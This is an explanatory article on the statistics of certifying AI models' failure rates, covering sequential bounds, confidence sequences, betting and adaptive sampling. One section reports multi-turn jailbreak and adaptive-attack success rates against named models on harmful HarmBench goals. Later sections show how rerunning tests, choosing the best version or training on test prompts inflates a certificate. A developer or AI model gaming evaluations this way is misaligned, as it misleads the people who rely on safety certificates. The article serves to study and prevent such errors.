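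Pilditch says the program guarantees the interval's width but not its frequentist coverage. In one simulation of yes-or-no scores, with moderate differences between questions, nominal 94 percent intervals contained the true value only about 80 percent of the time. He attributes this to how the statistical model behaves in limited samples, so the gap does not measure the harm from early stopping. He also warns that coverage may be too low when performance is close to 0 or 100 percent, as it would be for a model with a failure rate below 1 percent.

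## How can testers watch the results and still keep the guarantee?

The simplest solution is to set the number of prompts and the number of failures allowed before testing starts, and not change either. The tester can then read the answers as they arrive, and can stop early if the model has failed too many prompts to pass, since stopping at that point can't turn a fail into a pass.

Fixing the number of samples in advance can waste samples. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) describes this problem for image classifiers, which researchers usually test with 100,000 samples per image. Sometimes ten samples would have been enough to show that the image couldn't be certified. At other times 100,000 are too few, but the tester has already used up the whole allowance for error and can't run another test.

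### Dividing the 5 percent among a few looks

A tester who wants a second chance can plan in advance to check the results twice and compute a bound at 97.5 percent confidence each time. Each bound is false at most 2.5 percent of the time, so the two together lead to a false certificate at most 5 percent of the time, however much their data overlap.

At the first look, the model now needs 368 clean answers instead of 299. At the second, it may have one failure among 555 prompts, where a single test at 95 percent confidence would need 473. A model that fails on exactly 1 percent of prompts passes the first look with probability 0.99^368, or 2.48 percent. To pass only at the second look, it must fail once in the first 368 prompts and not at all in the next 187, which has a probability of

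368 × 0.01 × 0.99^554 = 1.41%.

Because the two looks share data, the total is only 3.9 percent, and about a fifth of the allowance goes unused. A tester who calculates the joint probability can use the rest to bring the second look forward to 497 prompts, which raises the total to 4.99 percent. Pocock's plan for clinical trials with five looks also accounts for shared data, so each look can use the 1.58 percent level rather than 1 percent.

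The shares don't have to be equal, and the number of looks doesn't need a limit. One of Voráček's schedules gives look number k a share of 1/(k(k + 1)), which is a half, then a sixth, then a twelfth. These shares add up to the whole allowance even if the looks never end. A tester who takes the first look at 368 prompts could allow one failure at 682 prompts, instead of 555, and still have later looks available.

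At the extreme, the tester looks at the results after every trial. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), which evaluates explanations of how neural networks work internally, does this and gives the nth look a share of the allowance proportional to 1/n². The first look therefore receives 61 percent of the allowance, although one clean answer is almost no evidence of a low failure rate. With exact bounds, this schedule would need about 1,840 clean prompts for a 1 percent certificate. The paper instead uses Hoeffding's inequality, a general-purpose bound that doesn't account for how little the results vary when failures are rare, so its version would need about 139,000.

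### Confidence sequences

Dividing the allowance among all possible looks produces a confidence sequence, a series of bounds U₁, U₂, and so on, one after each trial, with

Pr(p ≤ Uₙ for every n) ≥ 0.95.

A fixed-sample bound guarantees Pr(p ≤ Uₙ) ≥ 0.95 only for each n separately, so the share of tests with at least one false bound grows as testing continues. With a confidence sequence, at least 95 percent of tests never produce a false bound.

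Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in a short lemma in *Pay Once, Certify Every Round* why this makes any stopping rule safe. If the bound is false when the tester stops, then at least one bound in the series is false, which happens in at most 5 percent of tests. The guarantee therefore holds whatever the reason for stopping, whether the bound looks good or the money has run out. It holds even if a developer ends the test because customers have privately reported failures, a case that the Stopping Rule Principle does not cover.

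The tester can also keep the lowest bound reached so far, because if all the bounds are true, the lowest one is too. A model that qualifies for a certificate after one prompt therefore still qualifies if it fails the next.

### Betting against a high failure rate

Betting usually gives tighter bounds than dividing the allowance. The tester plays an imaginary game against the claim that the model's failure rate is 1 percent or more:

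1. The tester starts with a stake of 1 unit.
2. Before each prompt, the tester divides the whole stake between "failure" and "clean". The odds would be fair if the rate were exactly 1 percent. A correct bet on failure pays 100 times the amount placed on it, and a correct bet on a clean answer pays 1/0.99 times. A tester who expects a failure rate of 0.1 percent puts 0.1 percent of the stake on failure and 99.9 percent on clean.
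3. The judge labels the answer and the tester collects. A clean answer multiplies the stake by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009. A failure multiplies it by 0.001/0.01, or 0.1.
4. The tester certifies "below 1 percent" if the stake ever reaches 20.

If the failure rate is exactly 1 percent, the average multiplier is 0.99 × 1.0091 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 1, so the tester breaks even on average. If the rate is higher, the tester loses on average; at 2 percent, the average multiplier is 0.991.

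Ville's inequality then limits the chance of a false certificate. If a stake starts at 1, never becomes negative and does not grow on average, the probability that it *ever* reaches 20 is at most 1/20. To see why, suppose the tester leaves the game as soon as the stake reaches 20. The game is fair at best, so the average final stake over many tests can't exceed 1. If more than one test in twenty ended with 20 units, those tests alone would push the average above 1.

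The stake in this game is the likelihood ratio between failure rates of 0.1 and 1 percent, which is 15 after 299 clean answers. Voráček traces the strategy to the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald set out in a 1947 book.

To get a confidence sequence, the tester plays a separate game against each candidate failure rate and discards a rate once the stake against it reaches 20. The highest remaining rate is the upper bound. *Sim-to-Real Betting on the E-Process* (2026) gives the general form of this method, in which the tester chooses only how much to bet at each step. With Voráček's strategy, the remaining rates always form an interval, so a computer needs to find only its two ends.

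### The price in prompts

A tester who bets on a failure rate of 0.1 percent certifies after 332 clean prompts instead of 299. One failure divides the stake by ten and raises the requirement to 586 clean prompts, or 587 prompts in total.

The best rate to bet on is the model's true rate, which the tester doesn't know. A cautious tester can divide the initial stake among many rates and let each part grow or shrink separately. If the tester spreads it evenly over all rates from 0 to 100 percent, certification takes 984 clean prompts, mainly because most of the stake is bet on rates far above 1 percent and is soon lost. This version also provides a lower bound on the failure rate, which accounts for some of those prompts. Spreading the stake evenly over rates from 0 to 1 percent takes only 449 clean prompts but doesn't provide the lower bound.

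The table gives the total number of prompts needed to certify a failure rate below 1 percent.

| Method | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sample, with one column chosen in advance | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| Bet on 0% | 299 | never | never |
| Bet on 0.1% | 332 | 587 | 842 |
| Bet on 0.5% | 595 | 734 | 872 |
| Even spread from 0 to 1% | 449 | 683 | 882 |
| Even spread from 0 to 100% | 984 | 1,262 | 1,498 |

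The second row shows that the ordinary 299-prompt test amounts to betting the whole stake on "clean" for every prompt. The stake reaches 20 as early as possible, but a single failure reduces it to zero.

The test in the third row takes at least 33 more prompts than the fixed test, but a model can still pass it after a failure. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1 percent passes the fixed test 74 percent of the time, and otherwise the test is over. With the bet on 0.1 percent, the same model has a 72 percent chance of passing by prompt 332, 90 percent by prompt 587 and 96 percent by prompt 842. It is certain to pass eventually, after about 445 prompts on average. A model that fails on exactly 1 percent of prompts has just under a 5 percent chance of ever passing, however long the test runs. With repeated Clopper-Pearson bounds, its chance was 11.8 percent after five looks and 100 percent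 with no limit on the number of looks.

A badly chosen bet can prevent certification as well as delay it. If the true rate is 0.5 percent, the stake on 0.1 percent tends to shrink, and the model has only about a 51 percent chance of ever being certified, even though its rate is below the 1 percent threshold. With either of the even spreads, every model below the threshold eventually passes, although one just below it may need an enormous number of prompts.

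### Earlier savings in image classification

Voráček tested these methods on randomized smoothing, which protects an image classifier by running it on many noisy copies of an image and taking the most common label. If that label is frequent enough, no alteration to the image within a certain radius can change it. The tester has to estimate the frequency from samples, usually with a Clopper-Pearson bound and an error allowance of 0.1 percent.

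In an earlier adaptive method, Horváth and colleagues looked at the results after 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 samples and gave each look a quarter of the allowance. Voráček compared this method with a betting sequence and with a method that divides the allowance among looks taken each time the sample grows by 10 percent. The table shows the average number of samples each method needed to decide whether a CIFAR-10 image was robust at a given radius.

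| Radius | Four equal shares | Divided allowance, frequent looks | Betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,976 | 635 | 531 |
| 1.25 | 3,593 | 2,557 | 2,169 |
| 2 | 4,623 | 2,670 | 2,130 |

Betting reduced the number of samples by 40 to 73 percent. The divided allowance with frequent looks achieved at least 70 percent of that saving, so most of it came from looking more often. When Voráček retrained the classifier and repeated the experiment, betting still needed the fewest samples at two of the three radii, but it saved only 17 to 47 percent compared with the four-look method.

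### Uses on language models

*CELEUS* (2026), a method published in June, applies betting to benchmark evaluation. It starts with a large pool of questions and assumes that checking the model's answers takes the most effort. Before the evaluation begins, it makes a quick guess at the model's error on every question. In each round, it draws a question at random, favouring those where the guess seems least reliable, and checks the answer. It uses the result to correct the estimate for the whole pool, allowing for the unequal chances of selection, and then bets on the corrected estimate. Poor guesses make the test longer but don't affect its coverage.

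Half of the 5 percent error allowance covers the bets, so a candidate value drops out when the stake against it reaches 40. The other half covers the possibility that the pool differs from the population it came from. Evaluation stops when the interval is 5 percentage points wide.

In a simulation with 50 runs of 1,000 tests each, the interval at the stopping time missed the true value in 2.1 percent of tests. A plain betting method missed it in 3.0 percent. Cer-Eval, an earlier method that regroups the questions as results arrive, missed it in 16.1 percent, more than three times its stated 5 percent. This shows that Cer-Eval's error rate can be far higher than stated, but 16.1 percent is not an estimate of its usual rate, because the researchers built the simulation to expose this weakness.

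On three real benchmarks, CELEUS needed a median of 3,156 to 5,840 labelled answers, 54 to 62 percent fewer than plain betting. To measure the average toxicity score of text written by Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model, it needed a median of 529 evaluations instead of 745.5. That comparison may favour CELEUS, because the researchers tried five values of one setting on the same data and kept the best.

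An interval 5 points wide is too wide to certify a failure rate below 1 percent, and the correction for the pool limits how narrow the interval can be. For the toxicity test's pool of 99,442 prompts, the correction adds 0.47 percentage points on each side, even if the tester evaluates every prompt. Reducing the correction to 0.1 points would take a pool of about 2.2 million prompts. A certificate that refers only to the prompts in the pool would not need the correction.

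Mohandas (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models*, runs the test when a user asks a question. The system generates answers to that question one at a time, and an automatic checker marks each as valid or invalid. After every answer, the system recalculates an interval for the rate of invalid answers. It stops when the whole interval is below a chosen limit ("feasible") or above it ("infeasible"), or after 40 answers if neither has happened ("undecided"). It generates one more answer and shows it to the user only if the result is feasible. The rate therefore applies to one question, whereas a failure-rate certificate covers a distribution of prompts.

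Mohandas tried this on Llama-3.3-70B with a limit of 40 percent and an error allowance of 5 percent. The system accepted all the easy questions, after an average of 9.3 answers, and half of the medium ones. It rejected all the hard ones, many of which had no knowable answer, after an average of 6.1 answers. No question was left undecided.

The formula in the paper cannot produce these averages. At a limit of 40 percent, it requires at least 17 valid answers in a row to accept a question and at least seven invalid ones to reject it. The experiment must have used a different rule, so it is weak evidence for the stated guarantee. The formula is also a variant of Hoeffding's inequality, which is tolerable at a limit of 40 percent but not at 1 percent. At 1 percent, it would require about 32,300 clean answers, while the bet on 0.1 percent requires 332.

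Wang and colleagues apply betting to programs that improve themselves. In each round, such a program proposes several edited versions of itself and keeps one only if it scores sufficiently better than the current version on a fixed set of tasks. Their method, BranchCert, reads the scores in random order and stops when it can identify a good enough edit or conclude that there is none. It uses earlier rounds to predict each score difference and bets only on the prediction error. In six recorded runs in which a small language model rewrote its own instructions, BranchCert reached a correct decision in every round after reading an average of 19.4 percent of the scores. A version that assumed the worst about every unread score read 39.9 percent.

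### What the tester still has to get right

Ville's inequality requires fair odds, and the odds are fair only if the tester has described the draws correctly. For a failure-rate certificate, the prompts must be drawn independently from one distribution. Mohandas warns that repeated answers may not be independent if the model runs at a very low temperature or reuses stored computations. If a model gives the same answer every time, 17 copies of that answer contain no more information than one.

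Dependent draws are acceptable if the tester adjusts the odds for them. Suppose a tester draws prompts without replacement from a pool of 1,000 and bets against the claim that at least ten of them cause failures. After 500 answers without a failure, those ten must all be among the remaining 500 if the claim is true, so the fair odds now correspond to a failure rate of 2 percent rather than 1 percent. CELEUS and BranchCert both make such adjustments. Choosing prompts based on earlier answers also changes the odds and requires its own correction.

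The tester must also place each bet before seeing the answer. A tester who discards a prompt as "badly worded" only after the model fails on it is cancelling a losing bet. So is one who waits until the end to choose a rate, claiming the bet on 0 percent if there were no failures and the bet on 0.1 percent otherwise. Choosing this way would give a model with a 1 percent failure rate a 5.8 percent chance of being certified at prompt 299 or prompt 587, and later chances would add more. The tester can instead divide the stake equally between the two bets at the start. Certification then takes 313 clean prompts, or 664 prompts if the model fails on one.

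The same rule applies to the claim under test. *CITE* (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) certifies that a particular answer is the one a model gives most often to a question, and its guarantee requires the tester to choose that answer before sampling. It divides the allowance equally among three possible mistakes: misjudging the comparison with the runner-up, overestimating how common the chosen answer is, and underestimating an answer that has not appeared yet. The certificate does not show whether the model's most frequent answer is correct.

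A confidence sequence still guarantees only coverage. Mohandas proves that an answer shown to the user is invalid with a probability no higher than the limit, but the proof assumes that the interval for that question contains the true rate. If the interval is wrong and the system accepts a question with a 50 percent rate of invalid answers, the user has a 50 percent chance of getting an invalid answer.

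Betting also doesn't remove the effect of the mix of candidates. In the mostly bad pool of 1,000 models, a tester who keeps betting on a failure rate of 0.1 percent for as long as it takes will certify all 50 good models and about 47 of the 950 bad ones, so nearly half of the certificates will be false.

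## What happens when earlier answers decide which prompts are tried next?

People who look for failures usually choose their next prompt based on earlier answers. They follow up on a suspicious answer, or move to a new topic once they have found a failure. This is adaptive sampling, and its effect on a certificate depends on whether it happens within a trial or between trials. If each trial is a whole conversation, the tester can react to the model's replies during the conversation and still use the Clopper-Pearson bound, provided that the tester draws every conversation independently and by the same rule. If the result of one trial influences the choice of prompt for the next, the trials don't all share one failure rate and the binomial calculation is no longer valid.

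### Adapting within a conversation

Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, certify models on conversations of five questions. Their framework, C3LLM, comes from the University of Illinois and Amazon, like LLMCert-B. The main experiments cover 68 harmful goals from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests: 28 concern chemical and biological weapons or similar dangers, and 40 concern cybercrime. For each goal, the researchers collected 100 related but less harmful questions and linked those with similar meanings to form a graph. C3LLM draws conversations from these questions in three main ways:

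- **Random node** picks each question at random from those not yet used, ignoring the links. In the main experiments, it also puts a jailbreak in front of a question with probability 20 percent.
- **Graph path** moves along the links, so each question is related to the one before. In one version the last question can be any of the 100, and in the other it must be close to the harmful goal.
- **Adaptive with rejection** also moves along the links, but the odds for the next question depend on whether the model answered or refused the last one.

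The adaptive method chooses prompts based on the model's earlier answers in the same conversation, but not on the results of previous conversations. Each conversation therefore has the same probability of going wrong, set by the method and the model and independent of the other conversations, which is all the binomial formula requires. C3LLM draws 50 conversations for each goal and method, has GPT-4o judge the answers, and computes a two-sided 95 percent Clopper-Pearson interval.

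That interval bounds the probability that a five-question conversation, drawn by the named method for the named goal, contains at least one answer that GPT-4o judges to reveal the harmful information. It does not bound the share of harmful answers. Fifty conversations contain 250 answers, but n is 50 because answers in the same conversation influence one another. A tester who runs 299 such conversations and gets no harmful answer can certify that fewer than 1 percent of conversations contain one. Entering all 1,495 answers into the formula would give 0.2 percent, which the test does not support.

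The table shows results for cybercrime. Each entry gives the median lower and upper bounds over the 40 goals.

| Model | Random questions with jailbreaks | Adaptive with rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0–7.1% | 0–7.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8–20.5% | 19.5–46.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.6–31.4% | 31.8–60.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.4–66.3% | 39.3–68.2% |
| Mistral Large | 65.2–89.2% | 56.5–83.0% |
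| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.1–93.5% | 54.3–81.3% |

The adaptive method was much more effective than random questions against Claude Sonnet 4 and gpt-oss-120b, but Mistral Large and DeepSeek-R1 did worse against random questions with jailbreaks than against the adaptive method. A bound for one method is therefore little guide to another. Wang and colleagues attribute Nova Premier's low rates largely to built-in filters that block unsafe content. The 95 percent confidence level applies to each goal's interval, and the medians in the table have none.

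The adaptive path depends on refusals, so two models tested by this method do not get the same mix of questions. The comparison shows how they fare against the same simulated attacker. An article for general readers by members of the team, also called *How catastrophic is your LLM?*, criticises existing benchmarks for lacking confidence bounds on "worst-case conversational risks". C3LLM does not provide those either, because its bounds apply to average risk under a chosen rule. A human attacker who learns from one conversation and tries again could succeed far more often.

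### Moving on after a failure

Suppose half of a prompt distribution is about cooking, where the model never fails, and half is about medicine, where it fails on 2 percent of prompts. The overall failure rate is 1 percent, so a certificate stating that the rate is below 1 percent would be false.

A tester picks one of the two topics at random and keeps drawing prompts from it, switching only after a failure. This may seem sensible, since a failure shows that the topic has a problem and the tester wants to check the other one. If the tester starts with cooking, all 299 answers are certain to be clean. If the tester starts with medicine, they are all clean with probability 0.98^299, or 0.24 percent. The probability of false certification is therefore

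½ × 1 + ½ × 0.98^299 = 50.1%,

compared with 4.95 percent for 299 independent draws from the full distribution.

A larger test makes this worse. A tester who starts with medicine switches to cooking for good after the first failure, so no test can produce more than one failure. A test of 473 prompts can be passed with one failure, so every test of that length ends in a false certificate. After 1,000 prompts, the computed bound is at most 0.47 percent, less than half the true rate.

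The binomial formula assumes that every prompt has the same 1 percent probability of failure. In this test, each prompt's probability is either 0 or 2 percent, and the tester's rule leads them to try the 0 percent prompts more often.

Bayesians can often ignore a stopping rule, but they cannot treat these answers as draws from the full distribution. A Bayesian who gives each topic its own uniform prior learns nothing about medicine from 299 clean answers about cooking. The probability that the average of the two failure rates is below 1 percent is then only 1.7 percent, compared with 95.1 percent under a single uniform prior. This analyst can ignore how the tester chose the topics because the selection probabilities depend only on past data and therefore drop out of the likelihood, as *Unbiased estimation for response adaptive clinical trials* (Bowden and Trippa, 2015) explains.

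Medical researchers call this way of choosing "play the winner." A doctor repeats a treatment after a success and switches after a failure. This method distorts the results for each treatment as well as the total. In the example, when tests start with medicine, the average recorded failure rate on that topic is about 8 percent, four times the true rate. The tester switches topics at the first failure, so an early failure produces a very high rate that no later correct answers bring down.

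Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) prove in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* that this happens under general conditions. If researchers collect more data on options that have done well so far, the average result for each option underestimates its true performance. So the play-the-winner tester makes the model look too good overall and too bad on the topic where it fails.

### Chasing failures

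Testers who want to expose a bad model usually choose more prompts on topics where it has failed instead. Suppose the tester alternates between cooking and medicine until the first failure, then uses the rest of the 1,000 prompts on the topic where it occurred. That topic is always medicine, so the test finds 19 failures on average, or 1.9 percent.

With 1,000 independent prompts, 16 failures are enough to certify that the failure rate is *above* 1 percent. That certificate would be false here, and independent sampling would produce 16 or more failures less than 5 percent of the time. The tester who chases failures gets that many in about 77 percent of tests.

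The upper bound calculated from the same data is still usually true, but it is loose. Nineteen failures in 1,000 prompts give an upper bound of 2.8 percent, whereas the ten failures expected from independent sampling would give 1.7 percent. The upper bound keeps its guarantee if every prompt, given the results so far, is at least as likely to fail as one drawn from the full distribution. The tester can't be sure of this in practice, because a chance failure may lead them to a topic that is safer than average.

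Using earlier answers to steer later prompts away from failures makes the upper bound on the failure rate too low, which is the dangerous error in a safety certificate. If the prompts are successfully steered towards failures instead, the lower bound is too high and the upper bound is cautious. The upper bound from a red-team exercise, in which people search for failures, may therefore be safe to use, but the lower bound is not evidence about the failure rate on ordinary prompts.

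### Weighting the results

The simplest remedy is to draw 299 independent prompts for the certificate, search for failures with as many other prompts as desired, and report the search separately. This wastes information from the search, so a tester who wants to use all the answers can instead correct for the way earlier answers influenced the choice of prompts.

The tester can choose each prompt at random with known probabilities, which may depend on earlier answers, and record the probability of the prompt drawn. The tester then weights each failure by the prompt's probability under the original distribution divided by its probability in the test. For example, a failure counts double if its prompt was half as likely in the test as under the original distribution.

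Suppose the tester reserves a fifth of the prompts for the original half-and-half mix and uses the rest for cooking, the topic that looks safe. Each prompt then has a 90 percent chance of being about cooking and a 10 percent chance of being about medicine. A typical test of 1,000 prompts would give the following results.

| Topic | Prompts | Failures | Weight | Weighted failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
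| Cooking | 900 | 0 | 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 | 0 |
| Medicine | 100 | 2 | 0.5/0.1 = 5 | 10 |
| Total | 1,000 | 2 | | 10 |

The unweighted failure rate is 0.2 percent, and the weighted estimate is 10/1,000, the correct 1 percent. To see that this is no accident, let q be the probability that the next prompt is about medicine. The expected weighted failure is

q × 0.02 × 0.5/q = 0.01,

whatever the value of q. The tester can therefore change q after every answer without biasing the estimate, as long as q is set before the next prompt. Bowden and Trippa give the same argument for clinical trials. Survey statisticians have long used the method, which they call the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, to correct for groups they sampled too heavily or too lightly.

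The weights cannot recover information the tester never had a chance to collect. The original tester in this example was certain to stay on cooking until a failure, so q was zero and the formula divides by zero. A small q also makes the estimate unstable. In the table, one more failure on medicine would raise the estimate from 1 to 1.5 percent, and the estimate's variance is five times that of ordinary sampling. Bowden and Trippa point out that a weighted estimate of a probability can even exceed 100 percent. *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (2019) adds that if the selection probabilities shrink towards zero, extreme estimates become more common and the usual normal-approximation intervals can fail.

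A trial of ECMO, which oxygenates blood outside the body, became a warning against lopsided samples. According to *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, the doctors used a randomised version of play-the-winner to assign 12 critically ill babies to treatments. Eleven received ECMO and survived, and the one given conventional treatment died. The imbalance helped prompt a second trial with fixed assignment odds, and the controversy discouraged such adaptive designs for the next 20 years.

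### What steering costs a certificate

The weighted results give an unbiased estimate, but they are no longer a simple count, so the tester can't enter them in the Clopper-Pearson formula to get a certificate. If no prompt fails, though, the tester who reserves a fifth of the prompts can easily work out a valid bound. If the overall failure rate is 1 percent, the worst case is that all the failures are on the topic the tester neglects. Each prompt then fails with probability 0.1 × 0.02, or 0.2 percent, and the probability that none of n prompts fails is 0.998^n. This falls below 5 percent at 1,497 prompts, about five times the usual 299.

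The same disadvantage applies even when the tester favours the topic that looks *more* dangerous. A clean test doesn't prove that the suspicion was right, so the bound still has to allow for failures on the other topic. If the tester knows nothing for certain about where the failures are, sampling in the original proportions is the best way to get a certificate from a clean test.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* also recommends reserving a share of draws for the original distribution, which caps the weights. If the share is a fifth, no weight can exceed five. In one experiment, 70 percent of the draws came from the original distribution, and the rest were concentrated on changes to a small image classifier that seemed likely to have large effects. Certifying that a simplified version of the network agreed with the original at least 90 percent of the time took 131 samples with this method,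 compared with 64 with ordinary sampling. The paper concludes that steering is more useful for finding failures than for certifying that there are few.

Steering can make a failure-rate estimate more precise when the tester has a good idea of where the failures are. If the tester in the example put 90 percent of the prompts on medicine, the variance of the weighted estimate would be 45 percent lower than with ordinary sampling. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) applies this idea to models that almost never fail on a benchmark. It finds that their failures are concentrated in certain kinds of question, repeatedly adjusts the sampling towards those kinds, and uses weights to estimate the overall error rate. The weighted estimate is unbiased only if the adjusted sampling can still select every question the model might fail.

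### Adaptive benchmark tests

Organisations that test many models on the same questions can use old results to decide what to ask a new one. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) uses earlier models' answers to predict whether a new model will get each question right. Like CELEUS, the method gives the most informative questions a higher chance of selection and uses the new model's answers to correct the predicted score, dividing each prediction error by the question's chance of selection.

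The researchers tried the method on about 2,200 models and two sets of questions, repeating each test 100 times. With complete records for the earlier models, it was as precise as uniform sampling with four to five times as many questions. Coverage was close to the nominal 95 percent, falling short by less than 1 percentage point at the smallest sample sizes.

This guarantee is only approximate, however, and holds for large samples of a size fixed in advance. Wu and colleagues also calculated a standard interval that is valid at any sample size. With 1,200 questions, it extended 157 percentage points on either side of the estimate, so it ruled out no possible value. They say better exact bounds may be possible, but they did not develop any.

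*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) replaces the fixed-size interval with a confidence sequence, so the tester can stop at any time. It compares two ways of building one. One way is to bet on the corrected estimate. The other is to bet with likelihood ratios, like the tester who bet on a failure rate of 0.1 percent, but with a separate predicted probability for each question. In both cases, the program may use past answers to choose the next question, as long as every question keeps some chance of being chosen.

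In simulations of five kinds of model on 500 questions, with average scores from 16 to 94 percent, no method of choosing questions needed the fewest to reach a given precision in every case. Uniform sampling, which ignores earlier answers, was competitive in all five cases when combined with bets on the corrected estimate, and it sometimes beat the adaptive rules.

Poor predictions are only part of the reason. In a separate experiment, Hsu and Shekhar gave the program the true probability of a correct answer to every question. The rule designed to make the stake grow fastest still needed many more questions than uniform sampling when the bets were on the corrected estimate. A question that is unlikely to be selected gets a large weight, so one surprising answer could wipe out the stake. To prevent this, the program has to keep every bet small, so it needs more questions to rule anything out.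 Likelihood ratios were less affected by this problem but more affected by poor predictions.

The evidence is preliminary. Each average in the five-model comparison comes from only 16 runs. The program also checks a grid of candidate scores, and the researchers warn that this shortcut does not always preserve the guarantee. As with CELEUS, the narrowest interval they aimed for was 5 percentage points wide, which is too wide for a 1 percent certificate. But their explanation matches the arithmetic of the two-topic example, where neglecting one topic raised the number of clean prompts required from 299 to 1,497.

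## What does 95 percent mean when the best of many runs is reported?

The 5 percent allowance for error in a failure-rate certificate covers a single certification run. If a tester repeats the test and reports only the best result, the probability of a false certificate can be far higher than 5 percent, because each run is another chance to get a good result by luck. This holds even if every prompt was an independent draw and the tester fixed the size of every run in advance.

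### Repeating the test until a run is clean

Suppose a model fails on exactly 1 percent of prompts, so a certificate of "below 1 percent" would be false. The tester draws 299 prompts. If any answer fails, the tester discards the run and starts again with 299 new prompts. Each run is clean with probability 0.99^299, or 4.95 percent, so the probability of at least one clean run in N attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.0495)^N.

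The model's chance of getting at least one clean run is 5 percent with one run, 22 percent with five, 40 percent with ten and 64 percent with twenty. If the tester keeps repeating the test until the model passes, it will eventually pass, after about 20 runs on average. The table shows the chances for models with other failure rates.

| True failure rate | 1 run | 5 runs | 10 runs | 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
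| 0.1% | 74% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 72% | 92% | 99.4% |
| 1% | 5.0% | 22% | 40% | 64% |
| 2% | 0.24% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 4.7% |

Starting again is worse in the long run than looking repeatedly within one run. With repeated looks, a model that fails 2 percent of the time has only about a 0.3 percent chance of ever passing. Starting again removes the earlier failures from the count, so the same model has a 21 percent chance of passing at least once in 100 runs, and that chance keeps rising towards 100 percent with more runs.

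The discarded runs contain the evidence against the certificate. Over ten runs totaling 2,990 prompts, a model with a 1 percent failure rate fails about 30 times. The 95 percent upper bound for 30 failures is 1.36 percent. For a bound below 1 percent, a single planned run of 2,990 prompts could have had at most 20 failures.

Bayesians can ignore the reason for stopping, but they still need the results the tester left out. With a uniform prior, the probability that the failure rate is below 1 percent is 95.1 percent given the clean run alone, but less than 50 percent given the full results of 30 failures in 2,990 prompts.

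Even when the tester reports only the best of ten runs, the chance that its bound is false can't exceed 50 percent, because each run has at most a 5 percent chance of giving a false bound. The pooled bound keeps its 95 percent confidence level if the tester decided on ten runs in advance. If the tester would have stopped at the first clean run, the total number of prompts depends on the results, and the pooled answers need a confidence sequence.

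### Choosing among model versions

A developer usually has several versions of a model and wants to certify the one that does best. Pooling the answers doesn't help here, because each version has its own failure rate. Picking the version with the fewest failures is a sensible way to find a good one, but the guarantee has to hold even if all the versions are bad. If ten versions each fail on exactly 1 percent of prompts and each is tested on its own 299 prompts, the chance that at least one passes is again 40 percent.

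If all ten versions answer the same 299 prompts, the chance that at least one passes depends on how much their failures overlap. Versions that fail on exactly the same prompts pass or fail together, so the chance stays at 5 percent. If their failures are unrelated, it is 40 percent.

Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, estimate where real versions lie between these extremes. They ask how large a lead over a competitor a developer needs after privately trying 27 versions and submitting the best. Under their assumptions, 27 versions require the same lead as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how strongly the 27 versions' scores are correlated.

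Versions can also be less alike than they seem, so a developer can't assume that similar versions count as one. In one family of models that the researchers trained, the correlation between versions was 0.90 across all test questions but only 0.46 for the score that determines the ranking. That score gave equal weight to a large and a small benchmark, and 91 percent of its random variation came from the small one, on which the versions differed more. When the researchers treated each subject in the large benchmark as a block, the correlation of the scores rose to 0.92.

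### Choosing the judge or the prompts afterwards

A tester can also keep the model and change the judge or the prompt distribution after seeing the results. Each combination has its own failure rate, so picking the best result makes a lucky one more likely, as it does with model versions. The tester may also end up with an easier test, such as one with a more lenient judge. Allowing for the number of attempts corrects for luck but not for an easier test.

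Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, measured how much instruction wording affects the scores of six embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers for uses such as search. Benchmarks usually test these models with one instruction per task, and developers may supply their own. The researchers generated about 40 reasonable instructions for each of 11 tasks and compared the resulting scores with the published ones, which came from the default instructions. For most of the models, the published scores tended to be above the median for the generated instructions, though some were well below it.

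One model rose from fifth place to third when it was given its best instruction for each task and the others kept their defaults. The researchers point out that this can happen without any intent to cheat, because a developer may simply report the wording that worked best during development. They tested only small open models, but a safety tester who tries several wordings before settling on a prompt distribution faces the same temptation.

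### Retraining on the failures

Suppose a model fails on three of 299 prompts. The developer trains it to answer those three correctly and then repeats the test with the same prompts. If the training changed nothing except those three answers, the new version is certain to pass, although its failure rate on the whole distribution has barely changed.

The repeated test gives no valid upper bound for the new version, even with a correction for two runs. That correction works for versions that the developer chose without using the test prompts, but here the developer built the new version from the test results. The upper bound of 2.57 percent from the first test is still valid for the old version. The training may have fixed the problem beyond the test prompts, but testing this requires new prompts.

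The harm depends on how much the developer learns from each test. Suppose an outside tester keeps the prompts secret, reports only "pass" or "fail", and accepts at most ten versions. Until the first pass, every report is "fail", so the developer learns nothing about particular prompts. The third version, for example, is whatever this developer would build after two failures, regardless of which prompts caused them. A correction for ten runs is therefore enough, even though the prompts never change, because there are only ten versions to allow for. If the tester also revealed the failed prompts, the next version could depend on them, and there would be far more than ten possible versions to allow for.

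### Quoting the worst of many models

Selection can also make models look worse than they are. A group that tests many models might compute a lower bound on each one's failure rate and publish the highest as a claim about the worst model. With 299 prompts, seven failures give a 95 percent lower bound of about 1.1 percent. A model that fails on exactly 1 percent of prompts produces seven or more failures in 3.2 percent of tests. If the group tests 20 such models separately, there is a 48 percent chance that the highest lower bound is above 1 percent, which makes the published claim false. With 50 models, the chance is 81 percent.

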